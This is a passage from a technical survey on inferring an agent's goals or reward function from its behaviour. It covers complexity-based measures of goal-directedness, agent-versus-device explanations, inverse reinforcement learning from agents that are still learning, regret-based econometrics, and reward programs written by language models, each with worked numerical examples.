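g(π | U) = −log₂ Pr[U(π′) ≥ U(π)], with π′ drawn from a distribution ξ.

The probability of U is then proportional to 2^(g(π | U) − K(U)), so the best candidate is a simple goal that few policies achieve as well as the agent does. The result depends heavily on ξ. If ξ is uniform over all tables, the courier's goal scores 2,046 − 10 = 2,036 bits. A reward for taking the first street on the list, which might take 20 bits to describe, scores 2,026 for the courier who follows that rule. By this measure, the two couriers are almost equally goal-directed. If ξ instead gives each policy a weight of about 2^(−K), the scores are 1,000 and 0, a much more sensible result.

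Kosoy disagrees with Armstrong and Mindermann, who doubted that anyone could infer a reward from behaviour alone, but *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* expects a stable answer only as the agency measure grows without limit. It conjectured that in this ideal case the utility function is unique up to certain local changes, but an added note says this is false as stated, though other versions might be true. Even a correct version would be of limited use for helping people. The document points out that an agent in this limit is already optimal, so nobody can improve on its behaviour, and that for less capable agents, errors in the inferred utility might cancel out the benefit of better planning.

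### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues use Bayes' rule to compare two kinds of explanation for a system's behaviour. The system may be a device, which is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, or an agent, which is a goal together with a planner. Each kind has a prior probability of one half. In the general theory, a program of ℓ bits has a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), whether it describes a device or a reward. The agent is ε-greedy, which means it takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and one of the others with probability ε. The observer does not know ε, so it averages over all values from 0 to 1.

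They tested the approach in a gridworld where a triangle moves among walls and four coloured balloons. Each of four possible goals gives a reward of 1 for reaching one balloon. The devices respond only to the cell in front and the last action, which gives 24 situations and 4²⁴ (about 3 × 10¹⁴) deterministic rules. The table shows the negative log-probability of each path in nats, so a lower number means a better explanation.

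| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns when it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Changes its target midway | 64.5 | 30.3 if goals can switch, 92.1 if not |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

These results mostly agree with intuition. The straight path favours the agent explanation by more than 900 to 1. The slow path to the blue balloon favours it even more strongly, because the balloon is hard to reach and a simple reactive rule would probably miss it. Both explanations fit the random path less well than assuming that all four moves are equally likely, which would score 138.6.

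The experiment does not test a simplicity prior over goals, because all four goals have the same prior probability. The agent hypothesis has an advantage when it includes only four possible goals and the device hypothesis has many unknown action probabilities. BIC's penalty comes from the same effect. The advantage would shrink if the list of goals were longer.

With simplicity priors on both sides, the comparison is much less decisive. The possible devices then include an "interpreter" that runs any agent's planner on its goal. Orseau and colleagues note that describing an agent as a device therefore takes at most the interpreter's length in extra bits. For the courier this is about 1,000 bits, however long we watch her. A prior that also penalises running time weakens this limit, but the theory does not penalise the agent's planning time, so everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau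 and colleagues suggest compensating by lowering a reward's weight from 2^(−ℓ) to 2^(−2ℓ). This correction seems reasonable, but it is a choice about how readily to ascribe goals, and no principle of simplicity determines the factor of 2 in the exponent.

### The telos margin

*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin*, an informal proposal from an online forum, defines an agent's telos as

(complexity of the behaviour + a constant) − (complexity of the simplest utility function that the behaviour optimises).

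The second term includes the bits needed to pick out the behaviour from the others that are optimal for the same utility function. A utility of zero therefore doesn't reduce the total number of bits, because every behaviour is optimal for it and the whole behaviour still has to be specified. The courier's 961 ties likewise leave part of the behaviour to be specified.

According to the post, a pocket calculator has almost no telos because its "goal" of displaying the right answer is as complex as its behaviour. A machine that maximises paperclips has an enormous telos, and people are somewhere in between. These are judgements rather than measurements, and the one about paperclips is doubtful. The machine's behaviour looks complicated because it responds to every obstacle, but the Kolmogorov complexity of that behaviour cannot exceed the length of the machine's code. If the code is a short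 search program, the behaviour can be only slightly more complex than the goal.

### What excludes the wrong pairs

All these proposals deal well with two of the degenerate explanations from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, the zero reward and the reward for following the policy. The zero reward predicts nothing, and the reward for following the policy has a description as long as the policy's. For these two explanations, comparing the goal with the behaviour clearly works better than minimising the total length of a planner and a reward.

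However, simplicity does not exclude the negated reward. Kosoy's definition considers policies that achieve *at least* as much utility as π. If we change this to *at most* and replace U by −U, the same policies qualify and g changes by no more than a constant. The definition then describes an agent that seeks −U and fails, rather than one that seeks U and succeeds. Kosoy's definition excludes the failing agent because it assumes that agents are competent. That may well be sensible, but the opposite assumption is just as short. The telos margin also assumes competence, since it requires the behaviour to be optimal.

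The assumption in *Agents and Devices* is weaker than it looks, because ε can be anything from 0 to 1. The man who exercises in the morning and watches television in the evening has only two options, so an agent who wants exercise and has ε = 0.1 behaves exactly like one who wants television and has ε = 0.9. Averaging over ε therefore gives the two rewards the same probability on any record. The gridworld avoids this problem partly because its list of goals doesn't include staying away from a balloon. Limiting ε to values below one half would also solve the problem in the man's case, but that is again an assumption about competence.

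In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how much better a Boltzmann model predicts an agent than random choice does. They allow β to be negative, so a mouse that always goes away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always goes towards it. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. They mention that one could multiply the score by −1 when the agent does worse than chance.

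MacDermott and colleagues can rule out the reward for following the policy without penalising complex rewards, by letting rewards depend on states but not on actions. The best-scoring reward may still not be the true one. In a small gridworld, they widened the region that the agent was supposed to reach. The agent always went to the nearest part of it, so its behaviour fitted a narrower goal better than the true one.

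Assuming competence can also exclude the right explanation. For example, the man with 1,000 dilemmas chooses the better option every morning and the worse one every evening, so by his own values he is right in 1,000 of his 2,000 choices. Always taking the first option listed would do equally well, because each dilemma comes up twice. That rule takes only a few bits to write down, whereas the man's real reward takes about 1,000, so Kosoy's definition gives no credit to the real reward. A reward that treats his evening choices as what he wants does slightly better, with a g of about zero.

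### When the agent has not yet learned

Suppose the courier is new in town and often takes detours. In Kosoy's definition, a policy covers every possible history, including what the courier would do after a month of practice. An observer who knows the whole policy could still recognise her goal, since the early detours might be reasonable under a prior ζ that leaves her unsure of the map. But an observer who has seen only her first week could find many short programs that reach the depot as quickly, so g would be low even though she has a goal and lacks only skill.

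Being able to choose ζ also makes it possible to confuse beliefs with desires. If the courier rides past the park, she may wrongly believe that route is quicker, or she may like the park. The definition favours whichever explanation adds fewer bits to D(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U), which may not be the courier's actual reason.

The general theory of Orseau and colleagues allows an agent to learn about its environment, but the agents in their gridworld model already know the map. Their ε-greedy model treats mistakes as noise, and their timing has no effect. If each junction has one best street, ten mistakes in the first twenty choices followed by eighty correct ones are exactly as probable as ten mistakes scattered over all hundred. The version with switching goals does take account of timing, but in a way that suits learners poorly. The probability of a switch at step t is 1/(t + 1), so switches are most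 likely early on, when a learner also makes most of her mistakes. If the courier first rides to the old depot because nobody told her it had moved, the model is likely to infer that she changed her goal.

The telos margin assumes that an agent predicts its environment as well as an ideal learner with the same experience would, so the utility function has to account for any additional mistakes. If two couriers both wanted only to reach the depot but one learned more slowly, they would seem to have different goals, and the slower learner's would seem more complicated.

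## Theory of agents that learn while they are watched

When Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 1998, he asked whether an observer could infer an agent's reward while the agent was still learning, and not only afterwards (recounted in Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021, *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*). Most later methods assume that the agent has finished learning. If it hasn't, an observer using these methods can misread actions the agent takes out of ignorance as preferences, and a complexity penalty may not correct the error.

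### Sixty, thirty and ten, read as a learner's choices

In the earlier example, the agent that chose A 60 times, B 30 times and C 10 times had a fixed policy. Suppose instead that it was learning. Its true reward is 1 for A and 0 for B and C, but it did not know this at the start. It tried B 30 times and C 10 times, perhaps because someone had recommended B, then tried A and has chosen A ever since. Compared with always choosing A, its average shortfall is 0.4 per choice over 100 choices, but only 0.004 over 10,000. A no-regret learner is an agent whose average shortfall against the best fixed policy tends to zero as it makes more choices.

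An observer who ignores the order of the choices and fits one Boltzmann policy to all of them infers that B is worth log 3 ≈ 1.10 more than C, although the two are worth the same. The standard error is 0.37, so the difference looks well established.

Further observation doesn't help, because the agent never returns to B or C. Compare a model that gives B and C the same reward with one that lets their rewards differ. After n choices, both models give A a probability of (n − 40)/n, so they fit the A choices equally well. For the other 40 choices, the richer model gives B a probability of 30/n and C a probability of 10/n, while the sparse model gives each 20/n. The richer model therefore lowers −2 log L by

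2[30 log(30/20) + 10 log(10/20)] ≈ 10.46,

whatever n is. AIC charges 2 for the extra parameter, so it selects the false difference and keeps it however many A choices follow. BIC charges log n, which reaches 10.46 only at about 35,000 choices. The MDL code from the earlier table takes about 55,000.

When BIC finally drops the difference, it does so because its penalty has grown as the agent kept choosing A, and those choices are no evidence about B and C. BIC would drop the difference at the same point even if B really were better than C.

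The fitted reward for A is wrong too. It exceeds C's by log((n − 40)/10), which is 1.79 after 100 choices and 6.90 after 10,000, although the true difference is 1. Held-out data would not reveal either error. In a random sample of the record, B outnumbers C about three to one, as in the rest. If the observer holds out the latest choices instead, they are all A, and the two models predict them equally well.

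### Where the usual assumptions fail

The derivation of AIC assumes a second record generated by the same process as the first. For a learner, this could be the record of a new agent starting from scratch or the same agent's next 100 choices. The pooled fit gives A a probability of 60%, but an agent that has settled on A chooses it every time. This change of policy is easy to detect. A model that switches policy after 40 choices has a −2 log L of 45.0, compared with 179.6 for the best fixed policy, and needs only a few more parameters. But detecting the switch doesn't establish whether the agent learned something or its tastes changed.

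Learning also makes the choices depend on one another, because each one depends on the rewards the agent has received so far. The observer could restore independence by including the agent's memory in the state, but she can't see that memory. This dependence can change the result of applying a penalty. If the agent decided only once every ten rounds what to try next, its 40 early choices came from four decisions, three for B and one for C. The gain from a separate reward for B is then 1.05 instead of 10.46, which is too small to justify that reward under AIC.

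The Boltzmann model allows mistakes, but it assumes that the best option in each state is also the most frequent one. Our learner chose a worse option every time for 40 rounds, so an observer who stopped watching then would conclude that A was its least favourite. An observer who kept only the optimal choices would be left with choices of A, which imply only that A is at least as good as B and C. All other evidence about B and C comes from the period when the learner was choosing badly.

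Finally, a learner may choose an inferior option because it knows little about it, which is exploration, or because it wrongly expects a good result. An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) learner adds a bonus to each option's average reward so far and picks the option with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as the learner tries the option more often. Over T rounds, the learner picks an inferior option roughly (log T)/Δ² times, where Δ is the gap between that option's mean reward and the best option's. An option with twice the gap of another therefore gets about a quarter as many tries. A Boltzmann fit with β = 1 then estimates that the two options' rewards differ by log 4 ≈ 1.39, whether their true gaps from the best are 0.1 and 0.2 or 1 and 2.

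### What low regret reveals

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what guarantees an observer can have when inferring the reward of an agent that is still learning. The agent receives rewards, but the observer sees only its states and actions. At each of T steps the observer predicts a reward function, and the errors are added up. A guarantee is useful if it ensures that the total error grows more slowly than T, so that the average error tends to zero.

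They consider two kinds of learner. The no-regret learner only has to satisfy

(the best fixed action's total reward) − (the learner's total reward) ≤ f(T),

where f(T)/T tends to zero. If there are states, the comparison is with the best policy run from the beginning of the episode. Their other learner is Boltzmann-rational at every step, but for an estimate R̂_t of the reward instead of the true reward R*. The estimate has to improve quickly enough that

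Σ_t ‖R̂_t − R*‖∞ ≤ f(T),

where ‖·‖∞ is the largest error for any action and f(T) grows no faster than T^α for some α below 1. With states, a similar condition applies to the learner's estimates of Q in each state, according to how often it has visited that state.

The observer's error can also be defined in several ways. The best-response distance is the reward she would lose by optimizing her predicted reward instead of the true one. A stricter measure is the relative entropy between the Boltzmann policies that the two rewards imply. The strictest compares the two rewards number by number.

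| What the observer wants to match | No-regret learner | Converging Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| Best action | possible | conjectured |
| Boltzmann policy | impossible | conjectured |
| Reward, up to a constant | impossible | possible |

The observer can easily achieve the guarantee for the best action by predicting, at each step, a reward of 1 for the agent's last action and 0 for every other action. Acting on this prediction means copying the agent one step late. If there are no states and rewards lie between 0 and 1, her first guess adds at most 1 to her total error, and afterwards she repeats each of the agent's mistakes once. Her total error is therefore at most 1 + f(T), which is 41 for the A/B/C learner.

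Her prediction is essentially the reward from Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair, which values whatever the agent does. She can therefore meet this guarantee while learning nothing about what the agent wants except its favourite action. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that knowing only the best action may be of little practical use, for example when the environment changes.

For environments with states, they state a bound of |S| + f(T), where |S| is the number of states, and say that the same proof works if the observer copies the agent's last action in each state. The argument seems to require that mistakes be reversible. Suppose the first choice leads permanently to one of two rooms. One gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives none, and the agent picks the room with the reward. The observer must make her first guess before seeing the agent act. If she guesses wrong, her policy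 stays in the room without reward and loses about T.

### Why the reward remains unknown

The impossibility proof uses only an agent that always takes action a₁. With three actions, its reward might be 1 for a₁ and 0 for the others, or it might be ⅓ for all three. The agent behaves identically and has no regret in either case. The two rewards are √(2/3) ≈ 0.82 apart in Euclidean distance, so whatever the observer predicts, her total error is at least 0.41T for one of the two rewards. A similar argument applies to the Boltzmann policies, because one reward implies a policy that favours a₁ and the other implies one that chooses all three actions equally often.

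The result shows that low regret is too weak an assumption, because an agent that knew the best action from the start and never tried another also has low regret. This agent never learns anything, so the result doesn't show that learning hides a reward.

The theorem covers every method of turning a record into a prediction, including those that use a prior or a complexity penalty. But it concerns the worst case, and a good prior could still reduce the average error. Suppose the prior gives a probability of 0.9 to the reward that values only a₁ and 0.1 to the constant reward. Both rewards predict the same behaviour, so observing the agent never changes these probabilities. The observer's best prediction is the more probable reward, and her expected error is 0.1 × 0.82T ≈ 0.08T. This is much lower than 0.41T, but it still grows in proportion to T, and it depends entirely on the prior being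 accurate.

It is also not obvious which of the two rewards is simpler. Both have an L1 norm of 1, but the constant reward has a smaller sum of squares, while the reward that values only a₁ has fewer nonzero entries.

### Learners that keep trying everything

The converging Boltzmann learner gives the observer more information because it never stops choosing inferior actions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse an averaging strategy, which predicts the reward whose Boltzmann policy matches the frequencies of all past actions. This is the pooled fit that failed for the A/B/C learner. They fix the sum of the rewards over all actions to make the prediction unique.

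With k actions and no states, they prove that once the learner has tried every action, the error at step t is, with probability at least 1 − ε, at most

(2/(βκ_t)) √(2 log(2k(T − 1)/ε)/(t − 1)) + f(t − 1)/(κ_t(t − 1)).

The left-hand term covers the observer's error in estimating the agent's average policy from a limited sample. The other term covers the agent's own errors while its estimates were still wrong. Both are divided by κ_t, the smallest probability of any action, either in the record so far or under the true Boltzmann policy. If κ_t stays well above zero and f(t) is of order √t, the error falls roughly as 1/√t. A similar result holds for environments with states, where errors have less weight in states that the agent rarely visits.

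Suppose instead that after its first 100 choices the A/B/C learner becomes Boltzmann-rational for its true reward, with β = 1. It then chooses A 58% of the time and B and C 21% each. If the counts follow these probabilities, the inferred difference between B and C falls from 1.10 to 0.09 after another 1,000 choices. BIC stops selecting the false difference at about 190 choices in total, and AIC at about 480. Pooling works here because the agent keeps producing new evidence about B and C.

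The factor κ_t limits the practical value of the guarantee. With β = 10 instead of 1, the agent would choose B about once in 22,000 rounds. Dividing by κ_t would then multiply the bound by about 22,000, so an observer would need an enormous record before the bound implied anything. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the most competent agents, and it also requires the observer to know β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a constant β represents a lasting inability to choose the best action rather than exploration.

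They conjecture that some method can keep the total relative entropy to order β√(kT) when there are no states, and to order β√T times a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions when there are. The bound on rewards already implies a weaker version, because if every reward is off by at most d, the relative entropy between the Boltzmann policies is at most 2βd. The conjectured bounds are stronger mainly because they lack the factor 1/κ_t. They would also imply guarantees for the best action.

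### Values from auction bids

Economists had already used low regret to infer values from real behaviour. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) studied advertisers who bid for space beside search results. They assumed only that an advertiser's bids do nearly as well over time as the best constant bid would have done, so they did not need to know how she learns. Earlier methods assumed an equilibrium, in which every bid is a best response to the others.

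An advertiser gains v for each click and pays for it, and the observer wants to infer v. The auction's rules and the other bids reveal what would have happened if she had always bid some other amount b′. Let ΔP(b′) be the change in her average clicks and ΔC(b′) the change in her average cost. Her regret is at most ε if

v ΔP(b′) ≤ ΔC(b′) + ε for every b′.

Suppose a higher constant bid would have brought an advertiser 20 more clicks a day for an extra $60, and a lower one would have lost her 30 clicks a day and saved $45. If she has no regret, a click is worth between $1.50 and $3 to her. If we allow a regret of $15 a day, the range widens to between $1 and $3.75. For another advertiser, the same changes in clicks might have cost $30 and saved $75. She must have some regret, because without it a click would have to be worth both at most $1.50 and at least $2.50 to her. The smallest regret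 that makes her bids consistent is $12 a day, with a value of $2.10 per click.

Nekipelov and colleagues call the set of all consistent pairs (v, ε) the rationalizable set. Each alternative bid excludes everything on one side of a straight line, so the set is convex, and for each ε the possible values form an interval. Under mild smoothness conditions, the error in estimating the set from N sampled auctions is of order (log N/N)^(1/3). This error shrinks only slightly more slowly than that of a comparable method that assumes equilibrium.

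They applied the method to a week of data from nine advertisers on Microsoft's search engine Bing who changed their bids often. For almost 30% of the listings in an account, some value explained the bids with practically no regret. For the rest, the smallest possible regret was spread fairly evenly up to about 40% of what the best constant bid would have earned. They suggest that the advertisers were still learning how to bid on them. That is plausible in such a volatile market, but a value that changed during the week could also produce high regret, since the method assumes v is constant.

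The method narrows down v because the form of the reward is known. The advertiser wants clicks and dislikes costs, and the only unknown is how much money a click is worth to it. The observer can also calculate the results of bids that nobody made. In the A/B/C problem, by contrast, each option has its own unknown reward and none has a price. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and we allow an average regret of 0.4, every reward under which A is best fits the 100 choices, however B and C compare.

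To get a single estimate, Nekipelov and colleagues choose the value with the smallest regret as a fraction of what the best constant bid would have earned. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) uses the smallest absolute regret. Both rules assume the agent was as competent as the data allow. This is sensible for an advertiser who pays real money, but in the A/B/C problem, minimising absolute regret would favour a reward that is the same for every option, because then no choice can be a mistake.

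### Modelling the learning rule

With stronger assumptions, an observer can also model how the agent learns. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) describes a learner with two functions. One turns its current estimates into a policy, and the other updates the estimates after each episode. The observer simulates one copy of the learner for each candidate reward. For each episode, she calculates the probability that the copy would take the observed actions, fills in the rewards it would have received for them, and updates its estimates. Her posterior therefore depends on the order of the agent's choices.

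A learner's behaviour can reveal preferences that an expert's would hide. In one example, two buttons each produce an apple or a banana with equal probability. An agent that knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so its choices don't show which fruit it prefers. But a learner that gets an apple from one button and mistakenly believes the choice of button matters tends to press it again if it prefers apples and to switch if it prefers bananas.

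An observer who ignores the fact that an agent is learning may learn little about its reward from its behaviour. In one simulation with 25 possible rewards, an observer who treated a learner as having a fixed policy ended up giving the true reward a probability barely above her initial 4%.

Guo and colleagues show how much knowing the learning rule can help an observer infer rewards. They study successive elimination, in which the learner tries all remaining options in turn and drops an option once its average reward falls below the best by more than a threshold. The threshold shrinks as the number of tries grows, so an observer can tell how bad an option is from when the learner drops it. An observer who knows the thresholds can estimate how far each option falls short of the best, and one who knows them only up to a constant can still estimate the ratios between the shortfalls. Guo and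 colleagues prove a similar result for UCB learners.

An eliminating learner could also have made our 60, 30 and 10 choices of A, B and C. It would cycle through all three ten times, drop C, alternate between A and B for 20 more rounds, drop B, and then choose A 30 times. Since the threshold is proportional to one over the square root of the number of tries, C would fall short of A by about 1.7 (√3) times as much as B does. In this case B probably is better than C, although the pooled fit gets the size of the difference wrong.

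Other no-regret learners reveal much less. Guo and colleagues give the example of a learner that explores at random for about T^(2/3) of its T rounds (about 10,000 out of a million) and then commits to the option that looked best. Its choices show which option looked best but not by how much, because its exploration does not depend on the rewards.

Even an observer who knows the agent's learning rule cannot expect to know more than the agent has found out. Guo and colleagues prove that if the agent tries an option n times on average, no method can guarantee an expected error below 1/(16√n) for that option. An efficient learner tries bad options only about log T times in T rounds, so the error can fall very slowly. When T increases from 10,000 to 100 million, log T doubles and the lower bound falls by less than a third.

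For this reason, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, try to recover the agent's current beliefs about the rewards instead of the rewards themselves. They study learners that choose at random, with probabilities that depend on each option's estimated reward and the learner's uncertainty about it. If the observer knows the rule, the starting uncertainty and the noise in the rewards, she can calculate the current uncertainty from the past choices. She can then infer the differences between the estimates from the choice probabilities.

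This becomes unreliable once the agent has nearly settled on one option. Under the Boltzmann rule with two options and β = 1, a change in the choice probability from 0.500 to 0.509 corresponds to a change of 0.04 in the difference between the options' values, while a change from 0.990 to 0.999 corresponds to a change of 2.3. Petriconi and colleagues therefore count only rounds in which the agent is still exploring. They prove that in those rounds a slight mistake in the observer's rule causes only a limited error, provided that the rule's choice probabilities and estimates are both close to the agent's. The observer needs some other reason to think that her rule is that close.

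Other methods also assume a rule for how the agent learns. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) assumes that the agent changes its policy in the direction that most increases its reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) also assumes that the observer knows the size of each step.

### The simplicity of a rule and a reward together

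If the observer does not know the learning rule, she has to infer it along with the reward, and she faces Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again. The eliminating learner drops C after ten tries and B after thirty because of its rewards. A learner with a fixed timetable could make the same choices whatever its rewards were. The timetable must contain the numbers 10 and 30, but the elimination rule needs rewards precise enough to produce them, so neither explanation is clearly shorter.

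Penalising the complexity of only the learning rule or only the reward fails, as it did for a planner and a reward. A penalty on the reward alone doesn't rule out the timetable, which needs no reward, and a penalty on the rule alone doesn't rule out a greedy rule, which can leave all the complexity to a reward that changes from round to round.

Starting beliefs cause a similar difficulty. The agent might have tried B so often because it valued B, or because it began with too high an estimate of B's reward. Each explanation adds one parameter, so AIC and BIC penalise both equally. The order of the choices may help, since a false estimate should fade as the agent learns B's actual reward, while a stable taste for B should not. But an agent that grew bored with B would also choose it less over time. Wiewiora showed that a learner with suitable starting values behaves exactly like one that receives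 shaping rewards, so in problems with several states the two explanations can be impossible to separate.

Watching the same agent learn in new situations gives better evidence. If A stops yielding reward and C starts to, a learner that eliminates options will settle on C when it starts over, while one that follows a fixed timetable will still end up with A. If the agent settles on C, the observer can reject the timetable explanation, provided she knows what changed and can assume the agent's tastes stayed the same.

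However, observing the agent in new situations cannot rule out its mirror image, which here is a learner that has the opposite reward and treats every reward as a punishment and every punishment as a reward. This learner makes the same choices as the original agent at every stage of learning. The no-regret condition usually rules it out, because the learner gets steadily worse at obtaining what it supposedly wants, but this relies on the assumption that agents improve by their own standards.

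## Simulations in which the true reward is known

In a simulation, the experimenter writes the agent's reward, so she can compare it with the reward that an IRL method infers. Records of real behaviour don't allow this check. However, she also writes the planner and the features, and she usually gives the method most of that information. A good result therefore shows that the method works when its assumptions are true, but it is only weak evidence that the method works on agents whose planner nobody chose.

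An experimenter who knows the true reward can measure directly how far the inferred reward is from it. She can also train a new agent on the inferred reward and see how much true reward it earns, or count the states in which it acts differently from the original agent. Many experimenters rely on these indirect scores, although Choi and Kim found in grid worlds that inferred rewards of very different accuracy can lead to almost equally good policies.

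### Selecting a class of rewards

An observer often has to decide which features a reward may contain before fitting their weights. Qu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Model Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Structural Risk Minimization*, make this choice by using a complexity penalty to select among nested classes of candidate rewards.

Qu and colleagues measure misfit using the gradient of the expected total reward with respect to the policy's parameters. If a policy is optimal for some reward, this gradient is zero, because no small change to the parameters can raise the expected total. For each candidate reward, they estimate the gradient from every observed trajectory and average its size over all M trajectories. A reward that explains the behaviour well should give a small average.

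The penalty is based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit pure noise. Imagine labelling each trajectory +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, then searching the class for the reward whose values best match the labels. A rich class finds a good match even though there is nothing to learn. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, with weights that add up to 1, each feature contributes at most its largest size in the data divided by √M. The method then selects the class and the reward that minimise

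(average size of the gradient) + 2 × (upper bound on the complexity).

Qu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the selected reward's expected gradient size is at most the sum of any other candidate's expected gradient size, four times that candidate's complexity bound, and a term that shrinks like 1/√M.

They tested the method on a linear quadratic regulator, a standard control problem in which the next state is a linear function of the state and action, and the cost is quadratic in both. They trained a policy for 60 episodes and then recorded 1,000 trajectories of 50 steps, with γ = 0.9. The smallest of the five reward classes contained only linear terms, and each larger class added one kind of term: squared states, squared actions, cubed states, then cubed actions. The true reward used squared states and squared actions, so the third class was the smallest that contained it.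 Averaged over 50 runs, the misfit decreased until the third class and then hardly changed, while the penalty kept rising, so their sum was lowest for the third class. In a few individual runs, the method chose one of the two smaller classes.

This is a fair demonstration of a penalty that prevents overfitting, although Qu and colleagues did not compare it with AIC, BIC or another IRL method. The penalty on a feature also depends on the feature's units. Recording a position in centimetres instead of metres raises the penalty on the squared position by a factor of 10,000. The method also averages the sizes of noisy gradients instead of taking the size of their average, so even the true reward has a misfit above zero. A misfit may be small partly because the reward's values vary little.

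The guarantee concerns the gradient, not the distance to the true reward. Potential shaping leaves the gradient unchanged, and two other wrong rewards, the zero reward and the negated reward, also make it zero. The negated reward does so because a policy that is best for R is worst for −R, and the gradient is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum. Qu and colleagues exclude the zero reward by requiring the weights to add up to 1, and the negated reward by forbidding negative weights. The complexity penalty does not exclude either of them.

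### Planning less far ahead

An observer can also limit overfitting by changing the planner she assumes. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) starts from the observation that, when demonstrations are scarce, IRL often imitates an expert better if the observer assumes a discount factor γ̂ below the expert's true one, γ₀. She uses γ̂ both to infer the reward and to plan with it.

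Suppose she sees N pairs of states and expert actions in a world with |S| states and rewards between 0 and R_max. Xu and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, her policy falls short of the expert's by at most

[2R_max/(1 − γ̂)²] × √(log(|S||Π|/δ)/(2N)) + R_max(γ₀ − γ̂)/[(1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂)],

where |Π| is the number of policies that are optimal for some candidate reward under γ̂. The left-hand term represents overfitting. It grows with γ̂ and shrinks as data accumulate. The other term is the cost of planning for too short a future, and it disappears when γ̂ = γ₀. Some intermediate γ̂ may therefore be best.

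The bound is too loose to show which one. With γ₀ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, no policy can fall short by more than 100, and at γ̂ = 0.9 the short horizon alone contributes 90 to the bound. The claim that |Π| rises from 1 at γ̂ = 0 to nearly all policies as γ̂ approaches 1 also holds only if all candidate rewards agree on which action has the highest immediate reward in each state. Otherwise, the reward from Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair makes any given policy optimal at γ̂ = 0, so Π already contains every policy there.

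The experiments give better evidence. Xu and colleagues adapted Ng and Russell's linear programme and maximum entropy IRL, and ran both on four kinds of grid task with γ₀ = 0.99. Two kinds had a few rewarded goals (four on a 10 × 10 grid and six on a 15 × 15 grid). In the other two, the reward depended on nearby objects, linearly in one and nonlinearly in the other. They generated ten environments of each kind. They fitted a reward to 80% of the expert's choices with each of 20 discount factors, and kept the discount factor that gave the fewest errors on the remaining 20%.

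The best discount factor γ̂ was below 0.99 in all four tasks, for both algorithms and every amount of data. With little data, the number of states in which the learned policy differed from the expert's fell and then rose sharply as γ̂ increased. The best γ̂ was high when data were very scarce, because looking ahead helped to predict actions in unseen states. With more data it dropped, then rose again as overfitting became less of a problem. Discount factors selected by cross-validation did almost as well as those selected with full knowledge of the expert's policy.

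These scores, however, compare actions rather than rewards. A short horizon is a deliberate error in the discount factor, and in the corridor such an error led to a wrong reward that still predicted the agent perfectly. With plentiful data, the linear programme made few mistakes even when γ̂ was very small. Xu and colleagues attribute this to its ability to match the expert's actions step by step. The reward inferred with such a small γ̂ may be little more than a record of what the expert did.

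### Rewards written as programs

Kolmogorov complexity measures a reward by the length of a program, so it is natural to search for programs directly. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to write reward functions in Python. The model receives states from expert demonstrations and from a random policy, and writes an initial set of programs meant to score the expert's states high and the others low. An evolutionary search then improves the set, typically over 100 rounds. In each round, the language model rewrites a program using examples that the program scored wrongly, and the search keeps the best programs. In some experiments, Sapora and colleagues also trained an agent on the best reward and added its trajectories to the negative examples.

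The search does not penalise long reward programs. One, for setting a timer on an Android phone, is about 220 lines long. Any preference for simple or sensible rewards comes from the kinds of programs a language model tends to write, which is a prior that nobody has specified. Sapora and colleagues say this prior is why they needed few demonstrations.

They tested the method on BabyAI, a set of grid tasks with instructions in English. Each entry in the table is the success rate of an agent trained with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO. They compared the method with GAIL, Ho and Ermon's adversarial imitation method.

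| Task | True reward | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations | Inferred program, 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Open the door in a given place | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Open the door that matches the key | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Move two balls to opposite rooms | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One reward for many tasks | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

With 8 demonstrations instead of 2,000, the programs mostly did much better than GAIL. On simulated robots the advantage was smaller. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, an agent trained on the inferred program scored about 2,100, compared with 2,212 for one trained on the true reward and 2,056 for GAIL with 200 demonstrations. For a humanoid robot, GAIL scored 6,521 and the programs at most 5,921.

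The task with the door in a given place shows why such scores are a poor test of whether the inferred reward is right. Agents trained on the inferred reward succeeded every time, while those trained on the true reward succeeded only 39% of the time. The inferred reward cannot be more accurate than the true one, but it can be easier to learn from. The true reward comes only at the end of the task, while the inferred programs often add small rewards for getting closer. When an agent learned badly, Sapora and colleagues told the language model to make the reward rise steadily along the expert's path. This is sensible for training a robot, but it selects rewards that are useful for learning rather than those that match what the expert wanted.

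Readable code is easier to check than a neural network, but only if the reader checks the code itself, because comments can be wrong. According to a comment in the Hopper program, one line gives a bonus for negative values of a state variable x, but the line adds 2 × min(0, x), which is a penalty.

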